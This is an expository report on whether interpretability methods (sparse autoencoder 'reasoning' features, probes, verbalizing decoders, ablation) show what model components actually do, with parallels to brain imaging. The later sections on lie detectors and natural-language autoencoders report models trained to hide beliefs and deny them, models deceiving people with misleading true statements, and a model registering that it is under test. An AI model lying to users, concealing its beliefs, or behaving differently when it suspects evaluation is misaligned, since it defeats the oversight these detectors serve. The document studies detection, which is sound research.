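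With so many features to choose from, some will match any set of labels by chance. Suppose a researcher runs 14 puzzles, half of which require reasoning, and looks for a feature that fires on exactly those seven. A unit that fired at random on half of all puzzles would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of doing this, so a dictionary of 131,072 such units would contain about eight that match. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, warns of such spurious matches in larger dictionaries. Some labelled inputs in the database should therefore be held back, so that researchers can test a match on data that wasn't used to find it. The same study also shows that a concept can be too rare to get a feature. The model's training images included very few birds with purple underparts, and no feature for them emerged.

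Finally, results would have to carry over from one model to another. Models don't have shared coordinates like those of the brain, so researchers would have to match features by running the same texts through both models and comparing where the features fire. If two features each fired on 1,000 of a million words, they would coincide on about one word by chance, so coinciding on 600 would clearly show that they are related. But both might respond to the word "therefore", and then their agreement would not make "reasoning" a better label for either.

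Much of the tooling needed to measure selectivity already exists. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes programmatic access to all of the platform's data and full downloads for some autoencoders. A researcher with texts reliably labeled by cognitive process could run them through a model, record which features fired, and fill in the same kind of two-by-two table that Poldrack made for Broca's area.

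## Do features labelled as reasoning respond to reasoning?

Many researchers look for reasoning features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and keeping the features whose activity differs most. This is quicker than counting hits and false alarms. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features found this way. Most responded to a few inserted words, and none of the others they examined passed a second test.

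### Choosing candidates by contrast

Ma and colleagues took reasoning text from two collections. One holds 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and the other holds questions on many subjects with answers that spell out the thinking. Ordinary web text served as the contrast. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded the highest strength that each feature reached in each text. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's d:

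d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / pooled standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The team kept the top 100 features as candidates, and in the main experiments their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

An effect that is large by this convention can still be weak evidence about a single text. In one model, the team also calculated how often a feature would be stronger on a random reasoning text than on a random web text. The top 100 features averaged 67%, compared with 50% by chance.

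The contrast is also weak because worked solutions differ from web pages in subject, tone and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so a feature that responds to "wait" or "let" could rank highly. Ma and colleagues therefore also require that a genuine reasoning feature not activate on text that only borrows the phrases of reasoning, and that it still activate when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

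### Inserting a few words

To test whether borrowed phrases alone could activate the candidate features, the team listed the words and short phrases that activated each one most strongly. They inserted a few of these into web text, typically three words in a 64-token passage, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its largest response to any of them.

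They did this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, the layer, the reasoning collection or the method of ranking. In the 14 main ones, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. Pooling those 14 gives 1,400 candidates:

| Response to inserted words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
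| Negligible | 26% |

The range of 45% to 90% therefore includes features that responded only slightly. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, roughly half of the candidates responded, but no more than 8% responded strongly.

The mean can also exaggerate the effect of the few inserted words, which reproduced much of the response to reasoning text but not all of it. In the main configuration with the fewest responsive candidates, insertion raised the features' mean strength from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they reached on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text.

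### Searching for counterexamples

The team gave the unresponsive candidates, up to 20 per configuration, to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini read the passages that activated it and proposed a pattern that might explain them. It then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning to avoid the pattern. A passage without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original passages. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

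None of the 248 features examined in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One fired on "I need to press the collars separately," from advice about ironing. Another fired when a writer worked out in the first person how many stickers Jane had left, but not on an impersonal paraphrase of the same subtraction.

These examples are good reasons to reject the label "reasoning" for those features. They don't show how much evidence of reasoning a firing provides, because Gemini was searching for failures. Such a search may find three false positives even for a highly selective feature, and the false-positive rate depends on how common the texts that trigger them are. Ma and colleagues also don't report testing the procedure on features with uncontested labels, which would show whether a good feature can pass.

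Some of the texts are questionable too. In one original passage, the writer considers the state of AI research before answering a question. The paraphrase states only that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which arguably removes the reasoning. One of the texts labelled as non-reasoning explains what hikers must do to cross a mountain pass safely, which is reasoning about means and ends. Gemini wrote these texts and gave the final verdict on each feature, so the insertion test's result is the more reliable of the two.

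In a small steering study, Ma and colleagues also raised three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's score fell from 26.7% to 20% with one feature and 10% with another, and did not change with the third. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Several of these changes are large, although the abstract describes them as minimal. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's answers in general. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues don't treat steering as a reliable test of that.

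### Why sparse methods may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect these results. Suppose that each passage of reasoning produces an activation

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The term g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. In the model, g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions, and b sets its overall size.

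A common type of sparse autoencoder pays a penalty, λ, for each unit of strength it uses. If the directions are at right angles, the best solution shrinks every reading by λ/2 and sets readings smaller than λ/2 to zero. Take a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 directions of variation:

- The cue has a reading of 1, which shrinks to 0.8.
- The other readings are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so about 95 of the 100 become zero.
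- Measured by squared size, 64% of the cue survives but only about 1% of the variation.

The cue and the variation start out equally large, but the variation disappears because it is spread thinly across directions, and it disappears faster when there are more of them. This happens even if the autoencoder's dictionary contains every relevant direction, whereas absorption depends on a narrower feature taking over from a broader one. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token.

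The conclusion depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing all reasoning passages share. If reasoning had a stable direction, the penalty would preserve it as easily as it preserves the direction for "wait". The theory explains how an autoencoder could miss reasoning that has no such direction, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments.

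The stated conclusion also covers only single features chosen by contrast. A feature might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. A model might also spread reasoning over many features, or represent it in a form that no single direction captures.

### What defenders of reasoning features could reply

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately used cue words to look for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They noticed that such models often write words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", and proposed that these words mark moments of reasoning. They scored 65,536 features by their activity around ten such words, inspected the top 200, and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Ma and colleagues used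 the same autoencoder but chose their own candidate features, so they did not test those 46 as a set.

Defenders could reply that a cue word helps start the process. A language model reads back every token it writes, so writing "wait" may lead it to check its last step. When Galichin and colleagues amplified one of ten features they had picked out in earlier trials, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four correct answers out of 30. Ma and colleagues accept that amplifying a "wait" feature could produce more checking, but argue that the feature could do this by making the model write "wait", without representing the checking itself.

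A feature that detects the word "wait" is also unhelpful for reverse inference, because its activity adds no information beyond what anyone can read in the output.

Galichin and colleagues have better evidence that their features do more than recognise words. They trained autoencoders on different combinations of model and text, and looked for the 46 features in each. Only 4% appeared when the base model, which had not been trained to reason at length, read reasoning text, compared with 51% or 60% when the reasoning model read it, depending on the order of training. A feature that simply detected "wait" should also have appeared with the base model, because reasoning text is full of the word. But the team counted a feature as present only if its direction closely matched the original, and they acknowledge that training may have rotated some directions enough to hide a match.

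The strongest counter-evidence comes from He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They gave a model the same questions with two different instructions, one asking for a direct answer and one for step-by-step reasoning, so the subject matter stayed the same. They recorded activity at the first step of the answer, before the model had written any reasoning that could contain cue words.

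One feature in Llama 3.1 8B also responded to other prompts that encourage reasoning, such as "Think". When the model was asked to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", but without doing any calculations, the feature was less active than when the model answered directly. The feature therefore passed a test close to an insertion test.

Raising this feature at the first step increased the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.5% to 73.3%, although the prompt asked for a direct answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 79.3%. The feature's activity peaked early and then faded, and prompts that activated it more strongly did not produce more correct answers. He and colleagues call it a signal of a "reasoning mode" and don't claim to have isolated the mechanism of reasoning. Raising the feature also lengthened the average answer from 17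 tokens to 83, so a more modest label, "about to show its working", would fit these results equally well.

In another model, Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features cut the GSM8K score from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the answers stayed as long, which is evidence that the features affect more than length. However, the team suppressed them throughout the prompt and the answer, which may have damaged the model's processing more generally.

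Other studies report similar control over particular kinds of reasoning. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, copied features from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it, which made the answer more probable. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that a direction averaged from several features changed how much models reflected on their work. This is consistent with such processes involving many features. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) finds that features chosen for their effect on the next word were more likely to control a reasoning strategy than features chosen for their activity on cue words.

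Some of the researchers who reported the 46 features have also shown that a contrast can be misleading. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined a model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. They found 50 features that were reliably more active on the output of reasoning models than on that of ordinary mathematical models, but 40 of these responded to spacing, special characters and other aspects of presentation.

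### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some whose signal appeared to track the task by chance. A search through thousands of features can produce chance matches in the same way.

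Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of features, so chance doesn't explain their candidate features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a harder problem, in which a method finds convincing structure in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as high on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models.

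Text has structure of its own, and a network with random weights preserves some of it because it still turns different words into different activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, can therefore learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with negative film reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment. Similarly, an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one word or topic that the network has learned nothing about.

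*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 randomised versions in three experiments:

| What the probe predicts | Layers of the trained model that beat the randomised versions |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | None |
| The part of speech of each word | The middle layers only |
| The latitude and longitude of named places | Clearest in the final layers |

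In the film-review experiment, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, so the usual comparison would have counted them all as successes. For the place names, the randomised versions kept the trained word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each token. A probe could already predict much of the variation in location from these embeddings. The later layers added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing implies.

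The proposed test counts how many of B randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so even a small number can reach the usual threshold.

Researchers can randomise different things to answer different questions. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything to the words themselves. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained model. The paper calls this kind of comparison "a low bar", and a feature that only detects cue words could pass it. For example, training might well produce a feature that responds to "therefore" more selectively than any feature in a random network, but doesn't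 detect reasoning.

### Tests for a "reasoning" feature

Taken together, these studies suggest a sequence of tests:

1. **Match the contrast.** Compare answers to the same questions with and without reasoning, so that the subject does not differ.
2. **Correct for the search.** Allow for the number of features examined, and confirm the result on texts that played no part in choosing the feature.
3. **Compare with randomised networks and retrained autoencoders.** Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared.
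4. **Insert and remove cues.** Put the feature's favourite words into text without reasoning, and reword real reasoning to avoid them. Use a fixed set of texts and report how often the feature fires on each kind, so that readers can calculate a Bayes factor.
5. **Check the test materials.** Ask people who don't know how the feature responded whether each text contains reasoning. Include a feature with an uncontested label to show that a good one can pass.
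6. **Test the model at work.** Record the feature while the model solves problems, not only while it reads arguments, and compare problems that it has to work out with problems whose answers it has memorised.
7. **Intervene.** Raise and suppress the feature, and do the same to other features that are equally active.

The Llama feature that He and colleagues found has passed more of these tests than most features have. They found it using a matched contrast, it did not respond to cue words alone, and increasing its activity changed the model's answers. But its Bayes factor is still unknown, because they report its average activity and not how often it fires with and without reasoning.

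## Do trained decoders avoid the problem?

A decoder predicts a mental state, task or concept from a whole pattern of activity rather than from one region or feature. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on others, so they can measure its rates of hits and false alarms, which are usually unknown for single regions and features. But these rates hold only for the labels and conditions tested, and a decoder can score well by relying on activity that has little to do with the process the label names.

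### Reading a task from a brain scan

Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Volunteers in a scanner perform tasks that should engage different mental processes.
2. Software turns each scan into a list of numbers, one per voxel, and labels it with the task. A list may hold 10,000 to 50,000 numbers.
3. The researchers set some scans aside, often all of one person's, and train a classifier on the rest. A linear classifier learns a weight w for each voxel and a constant b.
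4. For a new scan, the classifier calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where each x is the signal in one voxel. A positive total means one task and a negative total means the other.
5. The decoder's accuracy is the share of the held-out scans that it labels correctly.

Testing on a new person shows whether different people share the pattern. Some experimenters also change the task. In 2005, Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier to tell whether volunteers were looking at stripes tilted at 45 or 135 degrees. They then overlaid the two sets of stripes and asked the volunteers to attend to one set. The same classifier identified the attended stripes nearly 80% of the time. With two equally common options, that accuracy gives a Bayes factor of about 0.8/0.2, or 4.

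A whole pattern can be much stronger evidence than a single region. In 2009, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson trained classifiers on scans of people doing eight different tasks. Tested on new people, the best classifiers named the right task 80% of the time, where guessing would get 13%. Weiskopf notes that dozens of small regions were also enough for an accuracy of 30% to 50%. If the tasks are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, the false-positive rate for each task is a seventh of the error rate. The Bayes factors are then:

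- Small regions: between 0.3/0.1 = 3 and 0.5/0.071 = 7
- Whole pattern: 0.8/0.029 = 28

Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from imaging data* describes a larger test with 338 people and 26 tasks. Accuracy was only 47%, but guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so the Bayes factor is still about 22 on the same assumptions.

A decoder that does better than chance may also provide very little evidence. In 2013, Soon and colleagues predicted with 59% accuracy whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers, using brain activity from four seconds before the people were aware of deciding. They took this as evidence of an unconscious intention, but 59% accuracy corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 1.4.

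These factors compare a task only with the others in the same experiment. As *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* points out, a decoder trained on a few mutually exclusive categories can't support reverse inference across all of cognition. It has to pick one of its labels even when none applies.

Knops and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements, which it did correctly about 70% of the time, and then applied it to scans of the same people doing arithmetic. Using activity in one part of the parietal lobe, it labelled 61% of additions as rightward movements and 49% of subtractions as leftward ones. The other 51% of subtractions were labelled rightward, so that label is weak evidence of addition, being only 1.2 times as likely for an addition as for a subtraction. Knops and colleagues concluded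 that the region contributes to both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that this brings back the original problem, because the same activity could now indicate an eye movement, some part of mental addition, or an operation common to both.

### Does the decoded activity carry out the process?

Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In *predictive* reverse inference, activity is a reliable sign that a process is taking place. *Functional* reverse inference adds that the activity is a sign because its function is to carry out the process. He compares predictive signs to medical biomarkers. For example, a high level of haemoglobin A1C is a good sign of diabetes but doesn't cause it.

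A decoder can predict the right label from activity that a different process produced. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* describes a decoder trained on about 39,000 brain maps from NeuroVault, a public repository, with 106 cognitive concepts as labels. On a separate collection of scans, it did better than guessing for 92% of the concepts that could be tested. But it identified face recognition mostly from the activity that volunteers produced by answering with their right hand. It also confused perceiving emotions with perceiving faces, because most of the emotion experiments had used pictures of faces.

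The size of a voxel's weight doesn't show whether the voxel takes part in the process either. Suppose the signal in region A reflects the task plus twice the effect of breathing, while region B's signal reflects breathing alone. A classifier can remove the effect of breathing by calculating A − 2B. Region B then has twice the weight of region A, although it contains no information about the task. Weiskopf cites a published example of this, and a study in which accuracy fell from about 72% to 50% as researchers chose settings that made the weights more reproducible, so the most accurate decoder may give the least reliable map.

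Activity in almost every part of the brain can also be informative about a single process. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf mentions a study that decoded reinforcement, the processing of rewards and penalties, from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major division of the brain. It would be hard to argue that reinforcement is the function of all these voxels.

Defenders of decoding can reply that the aim of reverse inference is only to establish whether a process is taking place, and that a reliable sign is enough for this. Del Pinal and Nathan take a similar position, since they want to know which processes a task engages, not how the brain implements them. A decoder also learns the link between activity and process within one experiment, without relying on comparisons across studies. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents decoding as a step towards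 principled reverse inference, but acknowledges that it tests a whole pattern, not the contribution of each part. Kragel (2018) likewise argues that brain maps and predictive models have different goals, since maps show where information is and models specify how activity in many places jointly predicts mind and behaviour.

This is a good reply for prediction, where Weiskopf considers decoders extraordinarily useful. But knowing why a decoder works helps researchers decide where else to trust it. A decoder that detects face recognition from right-hand responses will probably fail if volunteers answer aloud. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) note in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* that highly accurate decoders tend to be specific to one context. Decoders are therefore most reliable when a new task resembles the training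 tasks, but researchers mostly turn to reverse inference when a task is unfamiliar.

### What a probe can find in a language model

A probe is a decoder for a language model's activations. A linear probe takes the activation h from one layer and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in the activation, each multiplied by its weight. The rest of the formula turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that a concept is present.

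A more powerful probe, such as a neural network with several layers, can decode more from a model's activations, but it may compute some of the result itself. Suppose a language model reads "27 chairs" and its activation encodes the digits 2 and 7. With enough examples, a powerful probe could learn to classify such numbers as prime or not prime, even if the language model never computes this. A linear probe can compute much less, so its success is better evidence that the activation already encoded the information in a simple form.

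Researchers can check for this with a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, for instance by tossing a coin, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on the arbitrary labels, its score on parts of speech is little evidence about the model, whereas scores of 96% and 70% would be more informative. (Researchers who use probes call the gap between the two scores "selectivity", but in this report the word refers to a ratio.) Researchers can also compare the model with randomised networks, as in the "dead salmon" experiments, to test whether the information was already in the text.

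These controls can't show that the model uses the information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make accurate forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys stocks. Levinstein and Herrmann also cite Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. A probe's accuracy tests only the first condition, and testing the second requires intervening on the pattern.

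### Lie detectors

If a model encodes whether a statement is true, a probe might reveal when the model's output is false. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and also got good results. They then tested the probes on negated versions of the scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about half the time.

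| Layer, counted from the end | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The additional training used the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies. A probe that tracked truth should have scored about as well on the negated facts as on the originals, while one that ignored the word "not" should have scored a little under 20%. The results fell in between, which suggests that the probes relied on a mixture of cues that correlated with truth in the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could produce high scores on the original data, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia". More varied data can rule out some of these but not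 all, because researchers can only use statements whose truth they can judge themselves.

A method by Burns and colleagues avoids labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, which should have probabilities that add up to 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. But a probe can also reduce both terms to zero by outputting 1 for every plain statement and 0 for every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann found nearly this pattern in the last layer, where the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and the accuracy was 55%.

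In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported much better results with probes trained on the activations of models prompted to be honest or deceptive. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a problem in the released code for setting the threshold and revised the figure to 73.2%. That still gives a Bayes factor of about 73, but if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a flagged answer would have only a 7% chance of being deceptive.

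Cooney and colleagues also asked whether such detectors work on models trained to lie. A model that says something false after training may have come to believe it, or may just have learned a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. They therefore trained 13 models to show a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model reasoned that the user was female and translated "I went" into French with the feminine form "allée". When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

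The results below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

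Although the first probe scored 0.52, it still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so much of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the data. This probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the lies about gender, so training alone doesn't explain its failure. Training probably did cause the decline of the "did you lie?" probe, which scored 0.85 on those prompted lies.

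A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but the team had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing tools.

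Other recent work questions what these probes detect. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive people with misleading statements that aren't false, which even a perfect falsehood detector would miss.

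### Decoders that answer in words

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a decoder from Anthropic that writes a description of an activation without being asked a particular question. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study:

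- The *verbalizer* receives a single activation, which takes the place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to reproduce the activation's numbers.

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. If h is the original, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

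fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. To make them readable, the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize texts by imagining what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one, and first trained both parts on these summaries. A penalty then kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from ordinary writing. The descriptions sound like accounts of thinking partly because the training started with another model's guesses about thinking.

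Several tests suggest that the descriptions still contain real information about the model. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

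In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to look for faulty training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims about the text that the target model was reading, and they call the rate of false claims "substantial". This rate stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens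 were also more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked against the text, so their error rate is unknown.

### Does accurate reconstruction amount to selectivity?

A good reconstruction shows that a description contains a lot of information about the activation as a whole. Selectivity concerns one process, and a description can be wrong about that process and still score almost as well. For example, if the part of an activation that reflects a suspicion of being tested accounts for 0.1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the score by at most 0.001.

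A false statement can even improve the reconstruction. If a description names a Korean king who isn't in the passage, the name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of this when they deleted individual claims. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. They also found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely lowered the score. This makes it unlikely that the two parts communicate in a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because a paraphrase or translation preserves false claims.

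The team came closest to measuring selectivity when they studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those sets the model's own writing contained no mention of a test. The rate rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

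Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work (4%) as showing suspicion of a test. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the descriptions may have picked up the topic rather than suspicion. With so few transcripts, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%. If the team flagged 20% of the transcripts in some set of tests, a flag would favor a test over coding work by a Bayes factor of 0.2/0.04, or 5. That would be evidence that the transcript came from a test, not that the model suspected one. The sensitivity to suspicion is unknown because nobody can independently observe when the model suspects a test. The team therefore recommends using the rates only to compare conditions.

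In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that have an answer key. One task was to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. A copy of Llama scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with those labels, compared with 70 for a different model of similar size, which suggests that a model has some advantage in describing itself. But a model trained on these labels can also learn their mistakes. In another task, the models predicted how an output would change if an experimenter replaced part of Llama's internal activity, and the team could check those predictions by making the replacement.

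## Does switching units off or turning them up show what they do?

Decoding can't establish that a model uses the information in its activity, so researchers also change the activity and see what happens to the output. These experiments still don't fully show what a unit does, because a unit can be needed for a task without being specific to it.

### Three ways to intervene

*Ablation* removes a unit's activity, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the model then does worse on a task, the unit was contributing to that task, at least under the conditions of the test.

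In *steering*, a researcher adds activity by choosing a direction d and a strength α, then replacing the activation h with h + αd. If the output changes, the researcher has found a way to control the behaviour, though the model may not normally control it that way. Pulling the handbrake slows a car, but drivers seldom slow down like that. He and colleagues tripled Llama's mathematics score by raising one feature, which shows that the feature can trigger written reasoning but not that ordinary reasoning depends on it.

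*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "86 + 15 =" with 101 and "86 + 16 =" with 102. A researcher records one unit's value during the second sum and inserts it while the model processes the first. If the answer moves towards 102, the unit holds information that helps determine the answer. But it may hold only the last digit of the second number, while other units do the adding.

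### Needed for a task, but not specific to it

An ablation may make a model fail at arithmetic by damaging its ability to read the question, even if the ablated units don't do arithmetic. Similarly, a calculator with a flat battery can't multiply, although the battery doesn't do the multiplication.

Neuropsychologists faced this problem with brain-damaged patients, and their answer is the *double dissociation*. They look for one patient who has lost ability 1 but kept ability 2, and another who has lost ability 2 but kept ability 1. Here is the equivalent for a language model, with invented scores:

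| | Grammar test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90% | 90% |
| Units A removed | 50% | 88% |
| Units B removed | 87% | 45% |

Removing units A lowers the grammar score by 40 points and the arithmetic score by 2, whereas removing units B lowers arithmetic by 45 points and grammar by only 3 (last row). The second result rules out the possibility, left open by the first, that the grammar test is more fragile and almost any damage lowers its score first.

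A double dissociation doesn't identify the process, though. Units B might recognise digits, in which case the model could still add numbers written as words without them. The table also covers only two tasks, and units B might be just as necessary for logic puzzles. Like selectivity, specificity depends on the alternatives the researcher tests.

### Localizers borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find a volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same comparison to 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, recorded the output of every layer, and ranked the units by how much more active they were for sentences. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so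 the top 1% is about 1,300 units and the top 0.125% about 160.

The team then ablated the top units in ten of the models. Removing the top 0.125% lowered scores on three sets of language tests, with a large average effect (Cohen's d of 0.8). Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect (0.1). With the top 1% removed, the models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox". Mistral 7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still gave its usual answer, "jumps over the lazy dog", when random units were removed instead.

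The models needed these units for language, and the units responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code. But we would expect gibberish from a general breakdown as well as from a loss of language. Comparing with random units controlled for how many units the team removed, but not for how active they were, and zeroing very active units disturbs a network more.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so can't do any task presented in words. By contrast, patients whose brain damage is confined to the language areas have serious trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other minds remain largely intact. The ablations in models therefore didn't reproduce the dissociation that makes the human language areas look specialised.

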